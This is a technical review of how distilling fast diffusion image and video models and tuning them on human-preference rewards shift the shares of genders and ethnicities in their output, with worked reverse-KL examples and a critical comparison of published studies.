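Distillation trains a new network, the student, to do in one to eight steps what the original model, the teacher, does in 30 or more. This makes it harder to undo than a change of guidance scale or step count, which a user can reverse by changing the setting back. Some distillation methods are more likely than others to shrink the shares of small groups.

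### What the student copies

In consistency distillation, the student learns to predict the finished picture from any point on the teacher's path from noise to picture. Training penalizes it when two points on the same path lead to different predictions. If the teacher is deterministic, a perfect student would turn every starting noise into the same picture as the teacher. A noise that gave a female engineer would still give one, so the group shares wouldn't change. Real students make errors, but the training objective doesn't directly reward favouring the larger group.

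Adversarial distillation adds a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the student's pictures from a reference set, while the student learns to make pictures the discriminator can't distinguish from that set. In principle, this protects group shares. If the student made too many men, a picture of a man would be slightly more likely to come from the student, and the discriminator could learn to use that difference. But this is a faint signal compared with a malformed hand, so it may not have much effect.

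The discriminator's reference set matters too. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023), which introduced the method behind SDXL-Turbo, combines a discriminator that sees real pictures with a signal from the teacher. Turbo's group shares could therefore drift towards those of the real pictures. SDXL-Lightning is tied more closely to its teacher. According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), its discriminator at first receives the noisy starting state along with the picture, and stops receiving that state only in a later round of fine-tuning.

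Distribution matching distillation, or DMD, compares the student's overall output with the teacher's and ignores individual paths. *1.x-Distill* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The student makes a picture, the program adds noise to it, and two networks estimate the score at that point. One is the teacher, and the other trains continuously on the student's pictures, so its score points towards whatever the student already makes often. Subtracting this score from the teacher's gives the direction that makes the picture more typical of the teacher and less typical of the student, and training moves the student's output that way.

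### Reverse KL and the missing group

DMD's training procedure is designed to reduce a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = sum over all pictures x of q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

Here q(x) is the probability that the student makes picture x, and p(x) is the teacher's probability. The sum is zero when the two match everywhere. Each term is multiplied by q(x), so the sum is an average over the student's pictures, and a kind of picture that the student never makes adds nothing to it. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) points out that training then has no signal to bring that kind back. This makes reverse KL mode-seeking. Forward KL averages over the teacher's pictures instead, and becomes infinite if the student can't make any one of them.

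Suppose a teacher shows men in 80% of its pictures of engineers and women in 20%, and the student can cover only one of the two groups. If the student copies the teacher's pictures of men perfectly, it makes each one 1/0.8 times as often as the teacher does. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore 1/0.8 for all of them, and the loss is log(1/0.8) = 0.22. If it copies only the pictures of women, the loss is log(1/0.2) = 1.61. Minimizing the loss therefore produces a student that shows only men, which raises their share from 80% to 100%.

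Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, prove this for any number of separate kinds of picture. The loss is lowest when the student produces only the kind with the largest share. They also give a version for students that copy imperfectly, which adds a penalty for poor imitation to the −log term. In the example, producing only women, the smaller group, could give the lower loss if the penalty for imitating them were smaller than the penalty for the larger group by more than 1.61 − 0.22 = 1.39.

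Real students are less extreme because they can make both groups. A DMD student typically starts as a copy of the teacher, and if it can reach any mixture, the cost depends on its share of men, s:

cost = s × log(s / 0.8) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s) / 0.2)

The reverse KL is zero when the student's share of men is 80%, the same as the teacher's, and rises on either side. It is 0.04 at 90% and 0.22 at 100%, the same as for an even split. Reverse KL therefore doesn't make a flexible student drop the smaller group, but the penalty for doing so is small, which matters when few steps or limited training prevent a perfect match.

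DMD also averages the reverse KL over many noise levels, as Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *SDMD*. With enough noise, pictures of men and women overlap, so even a student that makes only men can get some information about the missing women. This doesn't always preserve the smaller group. In the paper's two-dimensional test, mode-seeking could still concentrate the student's samples on one of several clusters.

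### Students absorb their teacher's guidance

So far the target has been the teacher's unguided output. But developers usually distil a guided teacher, and guidance shifts group shares by itself. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) shows what this does to the training direction, which splits into two parts:

training direction = (prompted teacher score − student score) + (w − 1) × (prompted teacher score − null-prompt teacher score)

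The first part matches the student to the unguided teacher. The second is the familiar guidance term, which now changes the student's weights instead of a single picture. When *Decoupled DMD* trained with each part separately, the guidance term alone turned a slow model into a usable fast one, although longer training eventually ruined the pictures. The matching term alone worked much worse. *Decoupled DMD* concludes that guidance is the main cause of the conversion and that matching mainly keeps training stable.

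Other distillation methods also build guidance into the student. *Latent Consistency Models* (2023) trains its students on guided paths, with the guidance scale as an extra input. A student that runs with no added guidance therefore still has guidance built in, and comparing it with its teacher at w = 1 would count the effect of guidance as an effect of distillation.

Li and colleagues argue that strong teacher guidance at the highest noise levels, along with reverse KL, is an important cause of lost variety in DMD students. This fits the theory of ordinary guidance, in which the early pull towards the average causes most of the loss of less common kinds of picture.

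Yin and colleagues estimated how much guidance distillation had built into some students. They used prompts that didn't specify an object's color, and compared the color changes in each student with those caused by raising the guidance scale of its teacher, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). For DMD2, a student trained with an improved version of DMD, the changes pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical directions). DMD2 behaved roughly like SDXL at a guidance scale of 15, though researchers usually compare it with SDXL at 5.

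Turbo's changes had a similarity of only 0.27 to the effect of guidance, and no setting of its teacher, SDXL, came close to matching Turbo. The color distance between the two models stayed between 0.285 and 0.325 as SDXL's guidance scale rose from 3 to 9. Absorbed guidance could therefore explain much of the change in DMD2 but probably not in Turbo, at least for color.

### Two studies of the same students disagree

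Two studies have compared the demographics in SDXL's pictures with those in pictures from three models distilled from it, Turbo, Lightning and LCM (a latent consistency model). *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found all three less fair than SDXL. Yin and colleagues found a clear increase in gender skew only for Turbo.

*BiasIG* uses prompts that name an occupation, a personal characteristic or a social relation and leave sex, race and age open. Luo and colleagues made eight pictures per prompt and had a vision-language model label the people. They then compared the generated proportions with real ones, taken from US workforce statistics for occupations and from world population figures otherwise. The score is

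score = ½ × (cosine similarity between generated and real proportions + 1)

and they average it over the three attributes and all the prompts. Multiplied by 100, it came to 89.32 for SDXL, 87.81 for Turbo, 86.87 for LCM and 85.76 for Lightning.

Alongside their main study of color, Yin and colleagues ran a smaller test of demographics. It compared each student with its teacher, using 32 occupation prompts with 64 seeds each. The table shows their results next to the drops in *BiasIG* score, with 95% intervals for gender. The skin-tone and color columns give the distance between student and teacher, adjusted for chance.

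| Student of SDXL | Fall in *BiasIG* score | Gender amplification | Skin-tone shift | Color shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 1.51 | 0.070 (0.035 to 0.113) | 0.111 | 0.254 |
| LCM | 2.45 | 0.001 (−0.030 to 0.036) | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| Lightning | 3.56 | 0.001 (−0.031 to 0.039) | 0.016 | 0.060 |

Both studies find Turbo more skewed than SDXL by their own measures, but they rank the students in nearly opposite order. Lightning does worst in *BiasIG* but shows almost no demographic change in the other study. Yin and colleagues also tested an LCM student of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was slightly less skewed than its teacher, at −0.026 (−0.048 to −0.003).

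They don't define their gender measure. If it is the usual distance from an even split, Turbo's 0.070 means its pictures were on average 7 percentage points further from even than SDXL's. If it uses the gender balance, which runs from −1 to 1, the difference is 3.5 points.

The conflict most likely comes from the metrics. The *BiasIG* score combines sex, race and age, so Lightning could score worse without any change in its gender balance. Its skin tones barely changed either, so the worse score could come from age or from racial differences that skin tone doesn't capture. Luo and colleagues don't give separate figures for each student in the text, but they say most of the models they tested were fairly balanced by sex and much less so by race.

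A lower score can also come from a weaker stereotype. The US engineering workforce is 80.7% men. Measured against that share, a generator that showed only male engineers would score 98.6, while one that showed men and women equally would score 92.6. For jobs like this, a student model could lose points by becoming more balanced than its teacher.

The size of the falls is hard to judge because the scale is compressed. Measured against an even split, a drop of 1.51 points takes a group from 80% to about 84%, and a drop of 3.56 points takes it from 80% to about 89%. A gender shift as large as the second would lie well outside the interval that Yin and colleagues found for Lightning, which is another reason to suspect that Lightning's fall came from something other than gender.

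The choice of **prompts** may contribute, because *BiasIG* includes prompts such as "an attractive person" as well as 179 occupations. It probably isn't the main cause, because Luo and colleagues found that implicit bias varied little between occupations, characteristics and relations.

Chance variation between **seeds** is a weaker explanation. *BiasIG* averages over many prompts, so eight pictures per prompt should give fairly stable totals. Luo and colleagues report a variation of 0.97% between using one picture per prompt and eight. They call the students' scores significantly lower but give no intervals, which would be most useful for the small gap between SDXL and Turbo. In the other study, the estimates of "about zero" for LCM and Lightning are still consistent with an increase of up to 4 points.

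**Teacher settings** could matter, but the published papers don't give enough detail to check. Yin and colleagues ran SDXL with 30 steps and a guidance scale of 5. Luo and colleagues don't report their settings. If Luo and colleagues used weaker guidance, their SDXL would probably have been less skewed, and its students would have looked worse by comparison. The two studies may also have used different LCM models. Yin and colleagues used an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to SDXL, while *BiasIG* lists only "LCM-SDXL".

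The evidence that distillation increased gender skew is reasonable for Turbo and weak for LCM and Lightning. Settling the question would require gender scores from *BiasIG* for each student, and for SDXL at a known guidance scale. Neither study compared the students with training data, so even Turbo's result shows amplification only relative to the teacher.

### One teacher, three objectives

Turbo, LCM and Lightning differ in much more than their training objective. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, removed most of these differences. They distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step architecture with the same million pictures, and changed only the objective:

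- DMD2 combined distribution matching with a discriminator that used real pictures.
- ADD, the method behind Turbo, was used in a form that relied on a discriminator with real pictures, without DMD's matching term.
- MeanFlow taught the student the teacher's average velocity over a stretch of its path, which makes it a relative of consistency distillation.

To measure variety, they made 128 pictures for each prompt and calculated the expected best score among k of them. A model that keeps making nearly the same picture gains little from more attempts. Suppose one model always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 40% chance on every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the first model's expected success rate is 50% and the second's is 40%, but with eight attempts the first is still at 50% while the second reaches 98%.

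The DMD2 student improved at first but lost variety later in training. MeanFlow kept its variety and ended with better scores than the teacher. ADD's variety was fairly steady but well below the teacher's. The DMD2 and MeanFlow students both used a guidance scale of 3.5, so guidance alone can't explain the difference between them. DMD2 also declined at a scale of 1, and more sharply at higher scales. At a scale of 7, its best-of-64 score ended more than 11 points below the teacher's.

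This is good evidence that the objective affects variety and that guidance makes the loss of variety worse. Finished models show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. Every student was ahead with one attempt, but the teacher caught up in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of attempts grew. Only LCM-SDXL stayed ahead on every benchmark. In few-step video generators, distribution matching also lost its early lead over the teacher, while consistency distillation kept its variety better.

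None of this measures group shares. The benchmarks check things like the number, color and position of objects. A student could give every engineer the same pose and yellow hard hat and still show women 20% of the time, or vary the pose and lighting while showing only men. Even measuring variety in gender wouldn't be enough, because 80% men and 80% women are equally varied.

In Yin and colleagues' color data, students that lost more color variety also tended to shift further from their teachers, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across six pairs of models. But in 67 of 1,152 combinations of model pair and prompt, color variety hardly changed while at least 30% of the pictures, before the adjustment for chance, moved to a different color. General measures of how different two pictures look explained under 5% of the variation in color shift. A loss of variety is therefore a good reason to count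 groups, but measuring variety can't replace counting them.

### Repairing the first step

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, looked for the point where a DMD student loses variety. In a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, they replaced only the first step with the teacher's steps over the same range of noise, and kept the starting noises the same. Their variety score, the average difference between pictures from the same prompt, rose from 0.214 to 0.312. This was 91% of the gain from replacing more steps as well.

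Running the teacher takes time, so they then built a faster repair called ReSeed. It adds a small set of parameters to the student's network during the first step and switches them off for the rest. These parameters are trained to make the student's first step end close to where the teacher would be. For a student of FLUX.1-dev, ReSeed increased the parameter count by 0.002% and raised variety from 0.158 to 0.234, compared with 0.242 for the teacher. Reward model scores fell slightly.

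For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, ReSeed raised the student's variety to 0.294, higher than the teacher's 0.269. The repaired student had therefore not simply recovered the teacher's distribution. Tang and colleagues also found that the repair restored less variety when they trained it on a more strongly guided teacher, so a repair can pass on the effects of guidance, as distillation does.

Yin and colleagues tried a similar swap, using the teacher for the first part of generation, but they measured color shares instead of counting groups. The swap cut the color shift from 0.201 to 0.141 for DMD2 and from 0.297 to 0.160 for Turbo, and generation was still about four times as fast as with the teacher alone. This is the closest evidence that a first-step repair can restore the shares of an attribute the prompt leaves open. Gender may behave differently if later steps determine it. A tester could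 check this by repeating the swap with occupation prompts and counting the men and women.

Other repairs change the distillation itself. Li and colleagues turn off the teacher's guidance at the noisiest levels and keep it at the later ones, where it improves detail. *Data-Forcing Distillation* adds a signal from real videos, which could restore missing kinds of output but would pull group shares towards those of the new data. *SDMD* pairs each picture in a batch from the student with one from the teacher, then moves the student's picture towards its partner. If a fifth of the teacher's batch showed women and none of the student's did, some of the student's pictures of men would be paired with pictures of women, so this repair could change group shares fairly directly. Its published tests cover quality and general variety.

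Another option is to select from the student's output without changing the student. Yin and colleagues generated 128 candidates for each object and kept 32 whose colors best matched the teacher's. Measured by human labels, this reduced the color shift by 10% for Turbo, 12% for DMD2 and 35% for FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1-dev. Selection used up most of the time saved by distillation, and it can't add a group that the student never generates. They also tried twice to correct a student with further training, but both attempts made the color shift larger.

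The repairs meant to make the student match the teacher also reproduce the teacher's skew. If 5% of the engineers the teacher generates are women, the same will be true of the student after a perfect repair.

### A fair comparison of teacher and student

A fair test of teacher and student needs the same prompts, labeller and effective guidance for both models, and it should measure both against the training data. The student must have no preference tuning or noise optimization, because training or searching for a high reward can also change group shares.

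A tester can find the student's effective guidance by running the teacher at a range of guidance scales and picking the one whose pictures most resemble the student's. The tester should judge resemblance by something other than the group being tested, such as object colors. If the tester chose the scale at which the teacher showed the same share of women as the student, that choice would itself remove the difference the test is meant to measure.

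Here is an invented example for engineers:

| Pictures | Women |
|---|---|
| Matched training baseline | 25% |
| Teacher, w = 1 | 22% |
| Teacher at its default, w = 5 | 14% |
| Teacher at the student's effective guidance, w = 15 | 9% |
| Student | 8% |

The group's share is 11 percentage points lower than in the data for the teacher at its default setting, and 17 points lower for the student. Stronger effective guidance accounts for 5 of the 6 points between the two models, and the rest of the distillation process accounts for the other 1. The 6-point difference is the relevant figure for a user choosing between the models, but a developer deciding whether to replace the training objective needs the 1-point figure, because a new objective with the same guidance might recover very little of the lost share.

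When a student has no good match among the teacher's settings, as with Turbo's colors, it is better to report the gap at several teacher scales than to pick one. It also matters which model was the direct teacher. NitroFusion, a fast model that people use in place of SDXL, was distilled from DMD2, which was distilled from SDXL. NitroFusion's color distance was 0.269 from SDXL and 0.163 from DMD2, and DMD2's distance from SDXL was 0.249. Unlike these distances, which have no direction, signed changes in a group share add up along the chain, so they can show how much each round of distillation contributed.

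Stable Diffusion 1.5 suits the whole test because its training data is public and it already has fast distilled versions, including the LCM version and Hyper-SD15.

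## How training on human preferences changes who is shown

Preference tuning deliberately shifts a model's output towards pictures that score well. If scores differ between groups, such as men and women, the share of pictures showing each group will change too, even if nobody intended it. In distillation, which is meant to preserve the teacher's output, such a change counts as an error.

### How a reward changes group shares

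The usual training objective, as Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, set it out for image generators, is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, base model)

The base model is the generator before tuning. KL is the reverse KL divergence from the previous section, with the tuned model replacing the student and the base model replacing the teacher. β sets how heavily training penalizes distance from the base model.

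Both terms are averages over the tuned model's pictures, so they can be combined:

average of [reward(x) − β × log(tuned(x) / base(x))]

The reward equals β × log(exp(reward / β)), which allows it to move inside the logarithm:

−β × average of log(tuned(x) / (base(x) × exp(reward(x) / β)))

Up to a constant, this is −β times the reverse KL between the tuned model and the distribution in the denominator. Reverse KL is lowest when the two match, so the ideal tuned model is

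tuned probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp(reward(x) / β)

Suppose women appear in 25% of the base model's pictures of engineers, and every picture of a man scores 0.1 higher than every picture of a woman. With β = 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds that a picture shows a woman by exp(−0.1 / 0.05) = 0.135. The odds fall from 1/3 to 0.045, and the share of women falls from 25% to about 4%.

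| β | Women after tuning, from 25% | Women after tuning, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.025 | 0.6% | 2% |

In the standard formula for human choices, a gap of 0.1 means that people pick the man over the woman 52.5% of the time. With a small β, a preference this slight, which would be hard to notice in the data, can remove most of the women from the output.

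The direction of the shift depends only on which group scores higher. Unlike with guidance, it doesn't depend on which group is in the majority or what the null prompt produces. If women scored 0.1 higher in the example, their share would rise to 71%. If both groups scored the same, women's share would stay at 25%, so a neutral reward doesn't correct an existing skew.

Scores also vary within each group. The odds then depend on each group's average of exp(reward / β), and the highest-scoring pictures contribute most to that average. Suppose all pictures of women score 0.3, while half the pictures of men score 0.2 and half score 0.4. The two groups have the same average score, but with β = 0.05 the share of women falls from 25% to 8%. A reward model can therefore pass a test that compares average scores and still change who appears.

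DPO aims at the same distribution. It treats β × log(tuned / base) as the reward and fits that quantity directly to people's choices.

Real training only approximates this ideal, because it stops after a limited number of steps and some methods leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models tuned with DRaFT, which uses the reward model's gradient to adjust the generator, sometimes lose variety. Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses the penalty to limit such problems. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) derives an extreme case of training that scores each picture separately, where only the kind of picture with the highest average reward survives. As β approaches zero, the formula above gives the same outcome if all pictures of a kind score alike.

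### From human choices to reward models

Cai and colleagues traced skew from human choices to reward models to tuned video generators. They began with two datasets of people's choices between pictures. For HPDv2, annotators ranked groups of pictures, and for Pick-a-Pic, users of a web app entered prompts and chose the picture they liked better.

In the preference datasets HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, people sometimes chose between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman. When these pairs were grouped by what the person was doing, people chose the man more often for 18 of 26 verbs in HPDv2, and the woman more often for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

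Neither count is strong evidence of a preference. If each verb were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time. Counting verbs also ignores how many pairs each verb has, and the chosen picture may have been better for reasons unrelated to gender. But a preference too small to detect this way could still matter after tuning, as the 52.5% example shows.

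The test of the reward models was better controlled. Cai and colleagues used FLUX to make 100 pictures for each of many prompts that named an ethnicity, a gender and an activity, such as an East Asian woman baking cookies. They then used the reward models to score each picture against the same prompt with "person" in place of the gender. HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2, scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average than pictures of women. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored pictures of women slightly higher, by 0.10 and 0.12 standard deviations.

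All three started as CLIP, which had a gap of −0.07. Training on HPDv2 clearly moved HPSv2.0 towards men. The changes for HPSv2.1 and PickScore were too small to distinguish from chance, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.41. PickScore's slight lean towards women could therefore come from CLIP rather than Pick-a-Pic. HPSv2.1's training data is not public.

### From reward models to videos

Cai and colleagues then compared two released video generators with the models they were based on. They combined 42 activities with seven ethnicities in prompts that did not specify gender, and made ten videos per prompt.

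InstructVideo is a version of the generator ModelScope tuned with HPSv2.0. Its gender balance was 0.048 higher than ModelScope's on the scale from −1 to 1, which means men's share rose from 74% to 76%. The change isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11), even though HPSv2.0 gives men much higher scores.

T2V-Turbo, based on VideoCrafter2, had a larger and statistically significant rise of 0.073 (p = 0.009), from 88% to 92% men. But T2V-Turbo is also distilled, and a consistency model distilled from VideoCrafter2 without any reward had a gender balance of 0.803, compared with 0.758 for VideoCrafter2 and 0.831 for T2V-Turbo. On these figures, distillation accounts for about 0.045 of the rise and the rewards for about 0.027. Cai and colleagues didn't test this split, and it could easily be off by a few hundredths, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole rise to human preferences.

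Their most informative experiment starts from that distilled model and changes only the reward. They tuned the model separately with each of the three reward models. They also built two new reward models by fine-tuning CLIP on 2.94 million pairs of FLUX pictures that matched in activity and ethnicity but differed in gender. They trained one to score the picture of the man higher in every pair, and the other to score the picture of the woman higher. Both were also trained on about 540,000 ordinary HPDv2 pairs.

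| Reward used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Gender balance of the videos | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.803 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.912 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.227 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.371 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 0.958 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 0.308 | 65% |

In all five cases, the videos moved towards the gender with the higher average score. The two purpose-built rewards are the best evidence of cause and effect, because their training differed only in which gender won each pair. Both changed the ratio of men to women by a factor of about 5, with one raising it and the other lowering it as intended. These effects look unequal in percentage points because the starting point was already 90% men.

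The size of the gap predicts the size of the change poorly. HPSv2.1's gap is about a seventh as large as that of the reward built to favour women, yet HPSv2.1 shifted the videos further. One possible reason is that tuning depends on the highest-scoring pictures, which can't be identified from an average. Another is that HPSv2.1 rewards a trait more common in the model's pictures of women, such as the conventional attractiveness discussed in the next section.

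In the experiment, training with HPSv2.1 alone cut men's share from 90% to 61%. T2V-Turbo's videos showed more men, even though HPSv2.1 was one of its rewards. T2V-Turbo also used two other reward models, and they or the training settings may explain the difference. Knowing one of a generator's reward models is therefore not enough to predict which way its skew moved.

Cai and colleagues chose not to build a neutral reward because, they argued, it would reinforce the existing male skew. In the ideal case, a neutral reward would leave the skew unchanged. Their argument for a counterbalancing reward still holds, but such a reward has to suit the particular generator. The reward built to favour women would create a new skew in a model that already showed equal numbers of men and women.

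Tuning also made a person's apparent gender more consistent within each video. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which every frame received the same gender label rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Cai and colleagues see this as a way for tuning to entrench stereotypes. Clearer videos probably also lead to fewer labelling errors, and such errors make a lopsided share look more even. Fewer errors could therefore produce part of a small measured rise like InstructVideo's, but not a drop from 90% to 61%.

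### The ethnicity results

The published ethnicity figures need recalculating. Cai and colleagues score each group by its deviation from an equal share, so with seven groups no score should be below −0.143. But their tables include scores of −0.195 and −0.429. These would be possible if the equal share were based only on the groups that appeared in a model's videos, such as 20% for five groups or 50% for two. In that case, when a group disappears, the equal share rises and the score of every remaining group falls.

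The table converts the scores for White people back into shares on this assumption. The prompts here left both ethnicity and gender open.

| Model | Published score | Groups that appeared | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.769 | 5 | 97% |
| InstructVideo | 0.783 | 5 | 98% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 0.691 | 5 | 89% |
| T2V-Turbo | 0.638 | 4 | 89% |
| Distilled model, no reward | 0.641 | 4 | 89% |
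| With HPSv2.0 | 0.367 | 2 | 87% |
| With HPSv2.1 | 0.429 | 2 | 93% |
| With PickScore | 0.683 | 5 | 88% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that T2V-Turbo and tuning with HPSv2.1 both reduced the overrepresentation of White people. After the conversion, however, the White share did not change with T2V-Turbo and rose by about 4 points with HPSv2.1. The scores fell mainly because other groups disappeared. Black people appeared in about 4 of VideoCrafter2's 420 videos and in none of T2V-Turbo's. With numbers that small, chance could explain the loss of a single group. None of the changes in overall ethnic diversity was statistically significant.

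The link between human choices and the videos is also less clear for ethnicity than for gender. White people made up 43% of the ethnicity labels in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but this shows a preference only if they were less common among the rejected pictures. HPSv2.0 was trained on HPDv2, yet it scored White people slightly below the average for the seven groups. The videos showed almost only White people before any tuning, so most of that skew must have arisen earlier.

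### What the untuned model leaves out

All of these changes are measured against the model before tuning, so they don't show whether the tuned generator is more skewed than its training data.

Cai and colleagues examined WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned videos used to train the base generators. Its videos of the 42 activities they studied showed about 44% men (a gender balance of −0.11). Before preference tuning, ModelScope showed 74% men and VideoCrafter2 showed 88%, so both already showed far more men than the training videos. They suggest that the male skew came from the image models that the video generators were built on.

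WebVid isn't a matched training baseline, because it excludes those earlier pictures and its captions may differ from the prompts. Still, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Tuning with HPSv2.1 moved the distilled model far from its untuned version, but closer to both WebVid and an even split.

### Optimizing the noise of a single picture

A reward can also change a picture without any training. ReNO, a method of noise optimization, generates a picture, calculates how a small change in the starting noise would affect its reward, and adjusts the noise accordingly:

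new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of (λ × reward + regularization)

The regularization term limits how unusual the noise can become, and λ sets the strength of the reward. A negative λ lowers the reward instead of raising it. The generator's weights never change.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test whether reward models change the apparent race and gender of people when the prompt mentions neither. They ran 100 steps of ReNO on three distilled generators that make a picture in one step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The prompts described people in 15 occupations, such as a doctor working in a hospital.

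They needed starting pictures of Asian, Black, Latino and White men and women, but the generators rarely produce some of these groups from a neutral prompt. So they searched for noises that would produce them. The search used a prompt that named the gender for the first 200 steps and the neutral prompt for the next 200. Reference pictures of the intended group guided it throughout.

Optimization then turned many of these people White. With HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that began as non-White ended as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences, and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures of White people nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of pictures of women into pictures of men, and CLIP more than 26%. (The same audit found that optimization sexualized women more than men.)

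Lowering the reward largely reversed the racial pattern. More of the Asian, Black and Latino people kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward some people from other groups became Black. This helps rule out the possibility that the noises found by the search were unstable and any change would have produced a White person. In that case, lowering the reward should also have produced White people.

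The exact percentages are less certain. The starting noises were specially selected, so the racial labels of their images may change more easily than those of images from ordinary noises. A CLIP model assigned these labels, and optimization can alter lighting and texture as well as the person. Abdel Magid and colleagues show examples in which the person clearly changes, but people could check a random sample to measure how often the label changed without a visible change of race.

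These percentages also don't measure how preference tuning changes group shares. Noise optimization changes one picture into a nearby one with a higher reward. Tuning changes the weights, and so the probability of every picture the generator can make. It might raise the White share by making pictures of White people more common, without turning any particular person White.

Even with noise optimization, the final share of non-White people depends on the starting mix and on how many pictures change in each direction. Suppose 10 of 100 pictures show non-White people before optimization. If 76% of those become White and no pictures change the other way, the non-White share falls to 2.4%. If 5% of the pictures of White people also become non-White, it falls only to 6.9%. A user who optimizes every picture needs to know this final share, while a developer deciding whether to tune a model needs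 to count the groups in the tuned model's output.

### When scores follow stereotypes

To find out why the pictures changed, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of pictures in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. For occupation prompts, the gap between women's and men's scores tended to follow the share of women in that occupation in the US, with men scoring higher for mostly male jobs and women for mostly female ones.

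Men also scored higher for many mostly female occupations, while women rarely scored higher for mostly male ones. The gaps were widest for plain faces and smaller when the picture included a uniform or workplace, so some of the effect may occur because the scorer relies on gender when the picture has few other clues to occupation.

A reward like this can increase stereotyping without favouring one gender overall. Suppose women appear in 25% of the base model's images for "engineer" and 90% for "nurse". With β = 0.05 and a reward gap of 0.1 favouring the usual gender for each job, those shares become 4% and 98.5%. The average across the two jobs falls from 57.5% to about 51%, which looks like an improvement because it is closer to 50%.

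The racial scores depend even more on the test. In this audit, HPS ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest for both flattering and unflattering descriptions. Cai and colleagues found that both versions of HPSv2 scored White people slightly below average in FLUX pictures of everyday activities. The pictures and prompts differed, so both findings can be correct, but neither supports the claim that HPS favours one race in every setting.

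### Tests on tuned image generators

Direct tests on image generators show a similar pattern for gender. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used the gradients of reward models to tune two generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a smaller model of celebrity faces with PickScore. They generated 5,000 images after each of three rounds of training, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female than before tuning.

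HPSv2.1 and PickScore also shifted the video model's output towards women, whereas ImageReward and CLIP shifted images from women to men in noise optimization. This is more evidence that preference tuning has no single effect on gender. For a prompt that already shows mostly women, a shift towards women would increase the skew.

The effect of DPO likewise depends on the preference pairs used for training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 occupations and tested it on 10 others in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. The preferred pictures for each occupation covered both genders and three races equally, and the rejected ones came from the original model. Simpson's diversity index for gender, which is 0.5 for an even split, rose from 0.110 to 0.283. If every occupation had the same split, the majority gender's share would have fallen from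 94% to 83%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the balanced pictures, without any rejected ones, did slightly better at 0.318, so most of the gain probably came from the balanced pictures rather than the comparisons. The experiment shows that DPO can reduce skew when someone designs the pairs for that purpose, but not what it does with ordinary, unbalanced human choices.

In *PopAlign*, Li and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of choosing between single pictures, which is that one picture of a male doctor isn't biased and the problem appears only across many pictures. Their base model, Stable Diffusion XL, produced 6 women in 100 pictures for "doctor" and none for "engineer". They trained it to prefer a balanced set of pictures over a set from its own output, which reduced gender and racial skew with little loss of quality.

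*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why scoring sets of pictures makes a difference. Its reward counts how many groups appear at least once in a set of k pictures. A group with share q appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. If k is 1, the expected count is 1 whatever the shares, so the reward does not favor any particular shares. If k is 2 and the generator shows 10% women, a small increase in the share of women raises the expected count nine times as much as the same increase for men.

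In a test on an artificial problem with nine kinds of output, scoring outputs one at a time left the balance unchanged, while scoring them in sets of four or more made it almost even. Rewarding only one kind concentrated the output on that kind.

Onoda and colleagues also found little change when they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by scoring each picture separately. They rewarded seven colors, multiplying each color's score by PickScore to maintain quality. Their measure of color coverage went from 0.236 to 0.227 with separate scoring, but rose to 0.370 when they scored pictures in sets. Tuning with a preference reward therefore doesn't always narrow the range of output, at least for color.

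They then used sets to balance perceived race and gender. Their fairness score, which is 1 when all groups have equal shares, rose by 0.22 to 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev, while image quality and prompt fidelity held up. *HoloFair* (2026) also reports less skew in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after reinforcement learning with a reward for demographic balance, without a loss of visual quality. Both methods require the developer to decide in advance which groups to count, so they can't be expected to correct skew among other groups.

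## Sexualized and beautified images under preference optimization

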